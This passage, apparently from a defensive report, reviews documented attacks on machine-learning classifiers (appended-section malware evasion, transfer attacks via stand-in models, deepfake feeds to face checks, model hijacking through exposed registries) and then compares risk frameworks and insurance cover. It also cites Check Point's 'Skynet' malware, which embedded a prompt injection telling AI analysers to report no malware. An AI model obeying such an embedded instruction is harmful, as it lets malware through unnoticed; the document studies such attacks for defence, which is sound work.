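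It is less clear how many of those emails would have reached an inbox. MITRE calls the result a bypass but gives no count. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, covers versions up to 8 September 2019 and mentions delivery only as the attacker's goal. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), customers commonly use this spam engine with another scoring service, which might still have caught an email that got past the engine.

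Ordinary vulnerability tracking handles cases like these badly. A CVE number is the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw, and a company that tracked only high-severity CVEs would have missed both the Proofpoint and Cylance flaws. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the Proofpoint flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low. The CERT Coordination Center's note on Cylance lists no CVE number.

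### Kaspersky's test of its own methods

MITRE lists one of Kaspersky's antimalware models as the target of a 2021 exercise, but Kaspersky describes the target as a simple neural network that its researchers built to resemble the one in its product. They trained it on about 300 million files and set the cut-off so that it would wrongly flag one harmless file in 100,000. At that setting, it detected about 60% of malware.

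With full access to the network, Kaspersky's researchers hid about 89% of the malicious files it had caught before the attack. Out of 1,000 malware files, the network would have gone from catching about 600 to about 66. The attack only added new sections to each file, which usually doesn't affect how a program runs. But Kaspersky doesn't report running the altered files, and its algorithm simplified how it handled the features that record a file's text, so the rate for working malware could be somewhat lower.

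The researchers looked for an addition that would work on nearly every file, roughly as Skylight's had, but didn't find one. An average of all the successful additions hid 17% of the files, and a set of several averages hid 25–30%. Cylance's second model seems to have been an unusually easy target.

Outsiders could still attack a detector like Kaspersky's effectively. The product calculates a file's features on the customer's computer and sends them to the company's servers, so an attacker can study the calculation and use the product's verdicts as training labels. The researchers trained stand-in networks of different designs on a new collection of files. Attacks developed on the stand-ins worked about as well against the original network as direct attacks did, and sometimes better, though they took more steps.

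Kaspersky tried several defences. Defensive distillation and training on files with random additions both failed. A third method scored each file many times with random parts of the network switched off, since the scores of altered files varied more. It caught half the altered malware but also flagged about 10% of unaltered malware. Kaspersky doesn't give the rate for harmless files, which is needed to judge whether the method is usable in a product that must raise so few false alarms.

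A monotonic network looks more promising against this kind of attack. Its weights are all positive, so adding anything to a file can only raise the malware score, and attacks that rely on additions are bound to fail. The drawback is that no feature can count as evidence that a file is harmless.

Kaspersky says that fooling this network wouldn't by itself get malware past its products, because the products also use other models, detection rules and human analysts. That is plausible, but the researchers tested only the network. MITRE describes the tests as attacks on the antimalware product itself, but Kaspersky's article doesn't support that description.

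In a 2020 exercise, researchers at Palo Alto Networks attacked a detector for the machine-generated domain names that infected computers use to contact their controllers. Inserting one short string into each name cut the detection rate from over 70% to under 25% for all 16 malware families tested. MITRE lists the target as Palo Alto's own detection module, but the steps in its record describe an experiment on a publicly available model.

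### Two red-team exercises

Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal Azure cloud service in 2020. According to MITRE, the team logged in with a valid account, found the model file and its training data, and copied both out of the network. Having the full model let the team develop adversarial examples offline, which it then tested through an exposed interface and used against the live service.

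Query limits would have done little here, because the testers did nearly all their searching on a copy of the model. Tighter control over who could open the model file might have prevented the attack or at least made it much harder. MITRE gives no success rate, doesn't identify what the service classified, and cites no separate report, so the case mainly shows that the full chain of attack steps is possible. In a second Microsoft exercise that year, testers started from a public base model and used an automated system that kept altering an image, in ways people couldn't see, until the model misclassified it.

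MITRE's own red team attacked a commercial face identification service. Using a valid account, the team queried the service to find out which people the model could identify. It then trained a stand-in model on public data and calculated a pattern that would still work when the angle and light changed. The team printed the pattern and placed it in front of the camera, causing the service to make the specific mistake the team wanted.

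This attack physically evaded a real product, but MITRE doesn't report how many attempts it took. The ATLAS record labels the pattern White-Box Optimization even though the team had full access only to its stand-in model. Black-Box Transfer describes the step better, and an owner who reads only the label could wrongly conclude that keeping the model secret would have prevented the attack.

### Faces that never appeared before the camera

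Two people in Shanghai bypassed the face check on a government tax platform. They bought personal details and high-definition photographs on the black market and turned the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then sent the platform these videos in place of the camera feed. Once registered, their shell company issued fake tax invoices to clients.

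MITRE's case study says the pair "fraudulently collect[ed]" $77 million, and its fact sheet, cited earlier, calls the same sum a loss. But according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors put the face value of the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. If clients had used the invoices to avoid tax worth 10% of that amount, the state would have lost about $7.6 million. The newspaper, which relied on a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, says only that the scammers made millions of yuan.

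The case is well documented by the standards of this field, with named suspects, a prosecution and a suspect's description of the method. It also shows the limits of testing a face matcher alone. The matcher may have been right, since the video showed the face of the person whose identity the criminals were using, but the platform wrongly trusted that the video came from a live camera.

The same approach has since become easier. In 2024 the red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification, carried it out with an ordinary phone instead of the modified one the Shanghai pair needed. The team used face-swapping software to produce a live deepfake of a victim and fed it to a financial app in place of the camera picture. The deepfake passed both the face match and the liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a real person is present. The ATLAS record does not link to a published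 report or give a success rate, and iProov has a commercial interest in showing that other checks fail.

There is also some evidence of criminal demand. In October 2024, the security company Cato Networks reported that a criminal group was selling ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and matching selfie videos. MITRE classifies this as an incident and lists financial harm among the steps of the attack. But the record describes how a buyer could use the tool, names no victim and gives no amount lost, so it is better evidence that such tools are on sale than that any bank lost money.

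The most reliable loss figure comes from a much cruder fraud. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities. The state used the company ID.me to verify applicants by matching a selfie to an identity document. He obtained fake driving licences with photographs of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid him at least $3.4 million.

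The face matcher was correct that both pictures showed the same man, but the document check accepted forged licences. Comparing each new selfie with those of earlier applicants might have revealed one face under many names, though wigs would have made that harder. ID.me and the state eventually noticed the fraud and reported it, and in 2023 a court sentenced the man to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

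### Cropped logos and a failed instruction

Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages from the logs of a commercial detector, and ATLAS now has a case study on them. The detector combined several image models, each detecting a different sign of phishing. Besides the cropping and blurring mentioned earlier, attackers had stretched company logos, changed the lettering or left the logo out. The published tallies of these tricks total 147 for 100 pages, so some pages used more than one.

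The altered logos evaded the model that looks for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. The "successful evasion" was therefore of only one component, and MITRE records harm to users only as a possibility.

A newer approach appeared in 2025, when Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found a malware prototype called Skynet. It contained a written instruction for any AI system examining it to report no malware. The targets were detectors and analysis tools that use a language model, which may treat text inside a file as a command. The instruction didn't work on the models that Check Point tried, and the malware was unfinished. The prototype shows that someone outside the research community was trying to evade this kind of detector by mid-2025.

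### Why a chatbot is among the poisoning cases

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations, on 23 March 2016. Twitter users bombarded it with abuse, and within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised. The company said in a statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot before releasing it.

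Some of Tay's offensive posts involved no learning. CNN (2016) reported that Tay would repeat anything a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". This was a design flaw that removing the command would fix. In a poisoning attack, the abuse would have to change what Tay later said to other people. MITRE states that this happened, with Tay repeating abusive language unprompted to innocent users. Microsoft blamed a "specific vulnerability" but didn't explain what it was (The Next Web, 2016). Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the damage came from the repeat command and how much from poisoning.

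The chatbot Tay was one of the first cases in the catalogue. The *Case Studies Page* gives chatbots as an example of the non-security uses its editors wanted to include. The ATLAS entry for poisoning isn't limited to classifiers.

The Tay case has some bearing on classifiers that learn from their users, such as a spam filter that retrains on "not spam" clicks. It shows that strangers will organise to abuse that kind of feedback even when they make no money from it. They needed less than a day, so an owner who reviews user feedback once a week could discover the abuse far too late.

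But the Tay case is little help in estimating a classifier's exposure. It has no clean error rate for comparison, no count of poisoned messages, and no false label. The attackers also wanted to cause public embarrassment, whereas the fraud gang in the earlier example needs its poisoning to go unnoticed.

### The VirusTotal samples

In a 2020 case involving malware classifiers, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many samples in a short time to VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same creation time. McAfee concluded that someone had used a tool to generate variants of a single original.

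Many of the variants would not run, but several security companies started to classify them as the ransomware. According to MITRE, this poisoned the data that models use to recognise that family.

This looks like a real attempt to poison the data supply of working detectors, but nobody has identified the uploader or a motive, and a careless experiment would leave much the same traces. MITRE cites no published report and gives no measurements from before and after the uploads. The evidence shows that several companies labelled bad samples, but not that any detector missed more malware or raised more false alarms as a result.

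A company that trains on shared samples can look for the clues McAfee used. Grouping new files by similarity and creation time would have put these samples in one cluster, which the company could have counted as a single example. Running a few in an isolated environment would have shown that many were broken.

### Models that outsiders can change

An attacker who can edit a trained model does not need to poison its training data. In 2021 Li and colleagues at Microsoft Research took models out of Android apps and added a small extra network to each. When the extra network detects a visual trigger, such as an object held up to the camera, it replaces the model's output with one the attacker has chosen. Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

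The attack didn't require the original training data. The researchers found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, including apps for face authentication, banknote recognition and financial services. They tested modified copies, so a criminal would still have to get one onto a victim's phone, for instance through a compromised supplier. Filtering training data doesn't stop this attack, but an app could detect an altered model file by checking it against a trusted hash.

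The poisoning cases MITRE has added since 2025 include the purchase of expired domains in public image datasets, which an earlier section covers, and the exposure of stored models. In 2023, the security company Trend Micro searched the internet for private container registries, which hold packaged software ready to run, and found more than 8,000 that their owners had left exposed. About 70% let outsiders write to them as well as read them. The researchers found over 1,000 different AI models in the exposed registries, including some for recognising faces and identity documents.

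Trend Micro presents the case as the first in ATLAS to document this route through cloud infrastructure. The case does not show that anyone tampered with a model, and the researchers say only that an attacker could replace one. The practical risk to the owner of a face matcher is still considerable, because a modified model uploaded to such a registry could go into service at the next routine update.

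In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, showed that someone could register the name of a deleted account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and publish a new model under the old address. Software that still pointed to that address would fetch the replacement. The team demonstrated this through Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, using models that contained malicious code. An attacker could presumably distribute a backdoored classifier the same way. Requiring one exact version of a model and checking its hash would prevent the substitution.

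Real attackers have had this kind of access. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that intruders had been exploiting exposed clusters of Ray, software that runs AI jobs across many machines, for at least seven months. The intruders could reach credentials that would have let them replace victims' models, but the evidence Oligo reported was of cryptocurrency mining, which makes money immediately and requires no knowledge of the model. Oligo valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion, but that figure, like the face value of the Shanghai invoices, does not measure losses.

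### Simple methods and ordinary access

The attackers in the criminal cases used wigs, photographs, cropped logos and ready-made software. As far as the published accounts show, none of them calculated a gradient. The optimised attacks come from Microsoft, MITRE and Kaspersky, whose staff had the time and skill to build them. This fits the lower maturity grades that ATLAS gives to optimisation, although investigators may not recognise an optimised attack.

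Most of the attackers got access by buying the product, opening an account, logging in with valid credentials or finding a server left open. A threat model that assumes the attacker has no access to the system would have excluded nearly all of these cases, even though most of the attackers had no more access than a customer.

The mistake was often outside the model. Adversarial training would have done nothing about forged licences, a video in place of a camera, or scores in an email header. An owner with a limited budget should therefore test the parts outside the model first. Submitting a recorded video to a face check, reading a delivered email's headers, or trying to overwrite a stored model from an outside account costs little. If any of these works, improving the model's robust accuracy won't help much.

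Adding a second check is sensible, but its effect depends on whether it can flag inputs or clear them. The phishing detector caught the altered pages because its other components could flag a page that the logo model had passed. Cylance's second model could clear a file that the first had classified as malicious, so Skylight needed to fool only the weaker of the two.

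## What risk frameworks and laws require

Few owners of a spam filter, malware detector or fraud model have a legal duty to test it specifically for poisoning or evasion. The EU AI Act names both attacks, but its rules on them cover only "high-risk" systems, which excludes most security classifiers. Those rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The other frameworks are voluntary unless a customer requires them by contract.

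### The NIST framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) in January 2023 for organisations that build, buy or use AI. The framework expects a trustworthy system to be "secure and resilient", among other characteristics. It describes a secure system as one with protections against unauthorised access and use, and a resilient system as one that can return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as common security concerns but does not explain how to test for them.

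Evasion doesn't fit the definition of security well, because it needs no unauthorised access. A spammer who writes "pr1ze" sends an email like anyone else. The definition of resilience fits better, because it includes adversarial use of the model or its data. An owner who checks only passwords and permissions would therefore miss resilience, which is half of what the heading covers.

The framework's core is a set of outcomes under four functions. For the bank's fraud model, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) would lead to tasks like these:

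- Govern: the bank decides who is responsible for the model's risks and plans for a failure in data it buys from outside.
- Map: it lists the model's components, including outside data and software, and estimates the likelihood and size of each harm.
- Measure: it evaluates security and resilience and documents the results, with help from someone who didn't develop the model.
- Manage: it decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each major risk, writes down what remains, and makes sure somebody can switch the model off.

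Measure 2.7 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the item on security testing, is a single sentence that requires the system's owner to evaluate and document security and resilience. A bank could claim to have done this after running one weak attack and filing the result. While the framework was still a draft, Adversa AI, which sells AI security testing, asked NIST to extend the item. It argued that adversarial testing needs a baseline for coverage and quality, but the published version does not include one.

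For this item, NIST's companion Playbook also suggests red-team exercises and measures such as the time an attacker needs to get past the system (the entry is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*). But NIST describes the Playbook as voluntary and not a checklist.

Measure 1.1 may be more useful to an outsider judging the bank, because it calls for a record of the risks that the owner won't or can't measure. If the bank can't afford the 100 training runs that a good poisoning test might take, it should say so in writing, and an auditor can then see that the test wasn't done.

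NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on the online edition. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which doesn't affect the security passages. Version 1.0 describes evaluations of the framework's effectiveness as future work, so following it isn't yet evidence of lower risk.

### Two unfinished NIST documents

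NIST is writing two more detailed documents, the Cyber SI Profile and a set of control overlays called COSIS. It renamed them from the Cyber AI Profile and COSAiS because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Finding them on NIST's website may require searching for both the old and new names.

The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In the preliminary draft, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, give the highest priority to several tasks that bear on the two attacks:

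- Keep an inventory of data with its origin, since modified data could be a sign of poisoning.
- Record adversarial input as a class of vulnerability, alongside ordinary software flaws.
- Estimate the likelihood and impact of attacks, including poisoning and adversarial input.

The draft also recommends version control for training data and settings, because even a small change can have effects that are unpredictable without retraining and testing the model. It lists ATLAS as a source of threat information. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page gives the status as "Reviewing Comments", after working sessions in April and May 2026.

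The overlays adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI. NIST doesn't require anyone to use them, but they could matter a good deal to suppliers of US federal agencies because, as MITRE notes, those agencies generally follow the NIST process that draws on this catalogue.

NIST (2026) outlines an overlay for predictive AI with eleven example controls. Five belong to the "moderate" baseline that the overlay assumes an organisation already has, which leaves six to add. Under one of those six, which covers quality metrics, the organisation sets benchmarks for resilience against known attacks and is expected not to deploy a model that fails them. Another of the eleven calls for vulnerability scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline.

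Each example refers to attack identifiers from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, but none refers to backdoor poisoning (.023) or black-box evasion (.025). The two planned use cases are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, neither of which has an attacker as persistent as a malware author. NIST calls the list incomplete. It planned a public draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the January outline. The final version is due in 2027 if NIST has the resources.

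### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. The article's fifth paragraph requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

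The Act uses "model poisoning" more narrowly than the NIST taxonomy does, to mean tampering with pre-trained components used in training. Replacing a finished face matcher in an exposed registry would fall under a broader duty in the same paragraph of the Act, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, that needs an outside safety assessment. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The text adopted in 2024 leaves out many of the classifiers that criminals attack:

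| Classifier | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | Annex III doesn't list it |
| Malware detector | Usually not | Annex III doesn't list it, and a recital says that components used solely for cybersecurity aren't safety components of critical infrastructure |
| Card-fraud model | Usually not | The entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Face check that compares a selfie with a passport | Usually not | The biometrics entry excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity |
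| Cameras that search a crowd for people on a list | Yes | This is remote biometric identification |

Article 15 would probably not have applied to the Shanghai tax platform's face check even if it had operated in Europe, because it only confirmed that users were who they claimed to be.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules before they took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Machinery is now treated separately, and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission can add AI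 requirements for it through the machinery rules.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether weekly retraining would count as a significant change. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) for changes the provider planned and documented in advance. This is practical, but it means poisoned data could enter through an approved retraining process without anyone repeating the assessment.

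The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this duty applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever their offices are. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page also lists deployers, the organisations that use a system, but their main duties are to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider.

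To show compliance, a provider must prepare technical documentation before sale. It must include dated and signed test reports and describe the cybersecurity measures, where the training data came from, and how it was labelled and cleaned. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. For biometric systems, it needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied the official European ("harmonised") standards. Following those standards creates a legal presumption of compliance, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting them when the EU first proposed the delay. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

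### ISO, ETSI and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Its controls include recording where data came from, checking data quality, and verifying and validating AI systems. The accompanying guidance gives data poisoning as an example of an AI-specific security threat.

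An outside auditor can certify an organisation to this standard, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how well any classifier resists attack. A company could be certified and still sell a detector that fails against PGD attacks, as long as it followed its own process for accepting the risk. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and explains why it left others out.

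ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, including poisoning and evasion. It was still a draft in 2025, so an owner should check its current status before citing it in a contract. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal verification to assess neural networks over a stated range of inputs, but it doesn't set a minimum width for that range.

EN 304 223, which the European standards organisation ETSI announced in January 2026, is more specific about poisoning. It sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI and is based on a British government code of practice. Developers have to consider data poisoning in their threat models, document where public training data came from, supply cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, and test before release. They also have to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard sets no required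 success rate. Its scope mentions deep neural networks, including generative AI, so the owner of a fraud model made of decision trees should confirm that an assessor will treat the model as in scope.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents published in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification, testing and insurance. Certification involves an audit and repeated tests by outsiders, including tests of resistance to adversarial input. Insurers can use the results when they decide on cover.

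Those tests deal mainly with problems such as malicious instructions to a language model and unauthorised actions by an agent. A malware detector that only returns a label has no instructions to override and takes no actions. The requirement for outside adversarial testing could carry over to a classifier, but it would need different tests, like those described earlier. An AIUC-1 certificate for a supplier's customer-service agent provides no evidence about the supplier's fraud model.

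| Framework | Binding or voluntary | Attack named | Evidence asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary; under revision | Adversarial examples, data poisoning | A documented evaluation of security and resilience |
| NIST cybersecurity profile | Voluntary; preliminary draft | Adversarial input, evasion, data poisoning | Data inventory, recorded vulnerabilities, change history |
| NIST control overlays | Voluntary; outline only | Evasion, poisoning | Results against the owner's own metrics, scans after major changes |
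| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples | Technical documentation and signed test reports |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; certifiable | Data poisoning, in guidance | Risk assessment, data records, statement of applicability |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Voluntary guidance; draft in 2025 | Poisoning, evasion | No certificate |
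| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | General robustness | Results of formal analysis over a stated range |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Data poisoning, adversarial attacks | Threat model, data sources, hashes, security tests |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary; linked to insurance | Adversarial input | Outside audit and repeated tests |

### What two owners should keep on file

Suppose a company makes a malware detector and retrains it every week on samples that security firms share, and a casino buys a system that compares visitors' faces with a list of gamblers who have asked to be barred. The casino's system does remote biometric identification, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, so its supplier will have to comply with Article 15. The malware detector probably isn't high-risk, but if the company sells it in the EU, it comes under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital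 products whose main duties apply from December 2027.

| Document | Malware detector | Casino's face matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Reasons why the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply, and the Cyber Resilience Act file | The supplier's declaration of conformity and instructions for use |
| Threat model | A criminal who owns the product and can test files offline without limit | A barred gambler who controls their glasses, make-up and head angle but gets few attempts |
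| Data record | Source, date and hash of each batch, who labelled it, and any groups of near-identical samples | The supplier's list of training datasets, with proof that its software checked the hashes |
| Evasion test | Attacks with full access and from stand-in models, counting only altered programs that still run | Printed patterns under the casino's own lighting, with plain glasses for comparison |
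| Poisoning test | Success rates for increasing numbers of bad samples, over repeated trainings | The supplier's backdoor tests, naming the attacks it tried |
| Release rule | The highest attack success rate allowed, set before the test | The same limit, written into the purchase contract |
| Changes and incidents | Old models with their data, and the result of a practice rollback | System logs for at least six months, and reports of missed gamblers sent to the supplier |

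The casino also needs a record of who can edit its list of barred gamblers. An employee could defeat the system by deleting a friend's photograph. This is neither evasion nor poisoning, because the list isn't training data and the model hasn't changed, so none of the robustness tests would detect it.

Most of these documents can serve several frameworks. The malware company's test reports would support Measure 2.7, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and an ETSI assessment, so it has little reason to prepare separate tests.

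### "Appropriate" without a number

An owner can read all of these texts and still not know how robust a classifier has to be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and tries to connect the article's legal terms with those used in machine-learning research. For example, researchers often use "robustness" to mean either resistance to attack or performance when ordinary data changes. A provider could therefore test a face matcher in poor light and report good robustness without ever trying an adversarial pattern.

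Suppliers can also report results only for a small perturbation budget, because Article 15 does not specify which budget is "appropriate".

Its defenders reply that no single number could fit every use. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the requirement that technical solutions suit the risks and circumstances. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports NIST's view that organisations may have to give up some desirable properties to get others, depending on the use, and that reliable benchmarks are lacking.

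That reply seems right about a universal threshold. If the law required 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, even the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would fail. The same rule would be almost useless to a company that detects malware, because its attackers don't work within a pixel budget. The same attack success rate can also cause much more harm in one application than in another. If 10% of altered messages get past a spam filter, people delete some advertisements, but if 10% of altered malware gets past a detector, there could be several break-ins.

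Owners could still be required to state a number, and the EU AI Act already goes some way towards this. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and Nolte and colleagues hope their analysis will inform that work. A standard could fix the test method for each type of system, including what the attacker can do and who runs the test, and let the owner set the pass mark.

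NIST's draft control on quality metrics works roughly like that, except that nobody outside has to see the metrics, so an owner could set a very lenient limit and pass. Publishing the limit together with the threat model, or having an outsider run the test, would make this harder.

A usable rule also has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the malware company promises that no more than 10% of attacks will succeed, and an outside tester tries 500 altered programs that still run. If 50 get through, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate for that attack could easily be 12%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, the company should pass the model only if 38 or fewer get through.

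## Which insurance policies respond

Attackers will sometimes fool even a classifier that passes such a test, and its owner may want insurance for the loss. Few policies name evasion or data poisoning. Whether a policy pays usually depends on who suffered the loss, what they lost, and a few words in the policy that the insurer probably chose with other events in mind.

A policy can expressly cover a peril, which is called affirmative cover, or expressly exclude it. If the wording does neither for AI losses, the insurer has silent AI exposure. The policy may turn out to cover such a loss, but the insurer never priced the risk and the policyholder can't count on being paid.

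Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread worldwide in 2017, they found that policies written without cyberattacks in mind might have to pay for them. This became known as "silent cyber". Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the Lloyd's insurance market responded by requiring property reinsurance treaties to expressly cover or exclude cyber losses by 2020. According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, insurers are going through the same process with AI, but faster and with less agreement among themselves.

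Losses involving AI may be harder to match to a policy, because AI can contribute to one loss in several ways. When AI-written malware gets past an AI malware detector, AI is both the criminal's tool and the product that failed. Five kinds of policy might be relevant.

| Policy | What it mainly pays for | Words likely to cause a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The owner's costs after a security incident, and claims by people it harmed | "Unauthorized access", "security failure" |
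| Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) | Claims against a supplier whose product or service failed | "Negligent", "error" |
| Crime | Money lost through theft or deception | "Direct", "employee", "instruction" |
| General liability | Injury to people, damage to physical property, and wrongs such as defamation | "Property damage", "arising out of" |
| AI policy or endorsement | The AI failures that the insurer lists | "Model error", or an agreed level of performance |

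### The case for AI insurance in 2020

In *The case for AI insurance* (Harvard Business Review, 2020), Kumar and Nagle argued that companies would need separate insurance for AI. They asked insurance experts which AI failures an ordinary cyber policy would cover. The experts said it would most likely cover business interruption or a leak of private information, but probably not injury, physical damage or harm to a brand.

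Two of the examples involve attacks described earlier. Cyber insurance would probably not have paid if the bypass of Cylance's malware detector had damaged the company's brand. It would also be unlikely to help a company that hired a supplier's chatbot if users manipulated it into posting offensive messages, as they did with Tay.

Cover therefore depended more on the consequence than on the type of attack. If an evasive file shut down a customer's business, cyber insurance would probably cover the shutdown but not the embarrassment to the detector's maker. But Kumar and Nagle reported opinions and quoted no policy wording, so their list is a poor guide to any particular contract.

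They also expected large insurers to sell AI cover first, because specialists might lack the reserves. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, had been selling aiSure, its AI performance cover, since 2018. But Leung and colleagues found that by 2026 most affirmative products came from managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies that other insurers back.

### What 26 products claim to cover

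Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen are AI products or endorsements (changes attached to a policy), six are traditional kinds of policy, and six are exclusions or expected exclusions. They coded each pairing of a threat with a product or exclusion as affirmative, silent, excluded, or no public position.

Their rules for difficult cases matter a good deal:

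- If an insurer's public description names a peril, the code is affirmative, even if nobody has checked the contract.
- A general phrase such as "AI model error" also counts as affirmative if it plausibly includes the threat.
- An exclusion counts against every threat that its wording would capture, whatever the underlying policy covers.
- A claim that rests on a single press report counts as silent.

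Three people separately coded every combination, using language models to help find and check sources. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code where doubt remained.

Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no clear public position, 243 were coded affirmative, 127 silent and 91 excluded. Evasion had nine affirmative codes, tied with copyright and other intellectual-property infringement for the most of any threat. Data poisoning had eight.

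The codes record what insurers claim in public, not the terms of their contracts, so they don't show that these are two of the best-insured AI risks. Leung and colleagues call their affirmative counts an upper bound and expect that checking the actual policy wording would produce substantially fewer.

The full title of the evasion row is "Model Evasion / KYC Bypass", where KYC ("know your customer") means the identity checks that banks make. An insurer that covers deepfakes in identity checks could therefore receive a code in this row without intending to cover evasion of a malware detector.

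Some individual codes look generous too. As published, the matrix includes ordinary cyber policies among the nine, although the same paper describes their wording as built around unauthorized access, which evasion doesn't need. The nine also appear to include an endorsement from the insurer AXA XL, but the three risks listed on AXA XL's product sheet don't include evasion.

A difference of one or two codes means very little. The matrix is more useful for finding insurers to ask than for measuring how well they cover data poisoning or evasion.

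### Attacks without a break-in

Cyber policies often require a failure of network security that led to unauthorized access or stolen data, according to the law firm Kennedys. Its *Deepfake deception* warns that insurers may dispute a deepfake claim because the damage came from a convincing fake, not a network failure.

Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler raise the same problem with prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions that manipulate a language model into revealing protected data, with no break-in needed. The argument applies at least as well to a classifier, which is designed to accept inputs from strangers. Its strength depends on what the attacker did.

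| What the attacker does | Unauthorized access to the owner's systems? |
|---|---|
| Emails spam with a misspelled word | No, since anyone may send an email |
| Shows a camera a printed pattern | No |
| Uploads bad samples to a collection that the owner later downloads | No, the owner brought them in |
| Buys an expired domain listed in a public image dataset | No, the attacker owns the domain |
| Opens bank accounts under invented names and makes sham payments | Disputable, since the bank approved the accounts but didn't know who held them |
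| Changes labels with a stolen password | Yes |
| Replaces a model in an exposed registry | Probably, though the insurer may ask why outsiders could write to it |

"Security failure" can be broader than "unauthorized access". A malware detector is a security control, so its owner can reasonably argue that security failed when it let a malicious file through. The argument is weaker for a fraud model, which protects money more than computers, and weaker still for a spam filter that let through advertising.

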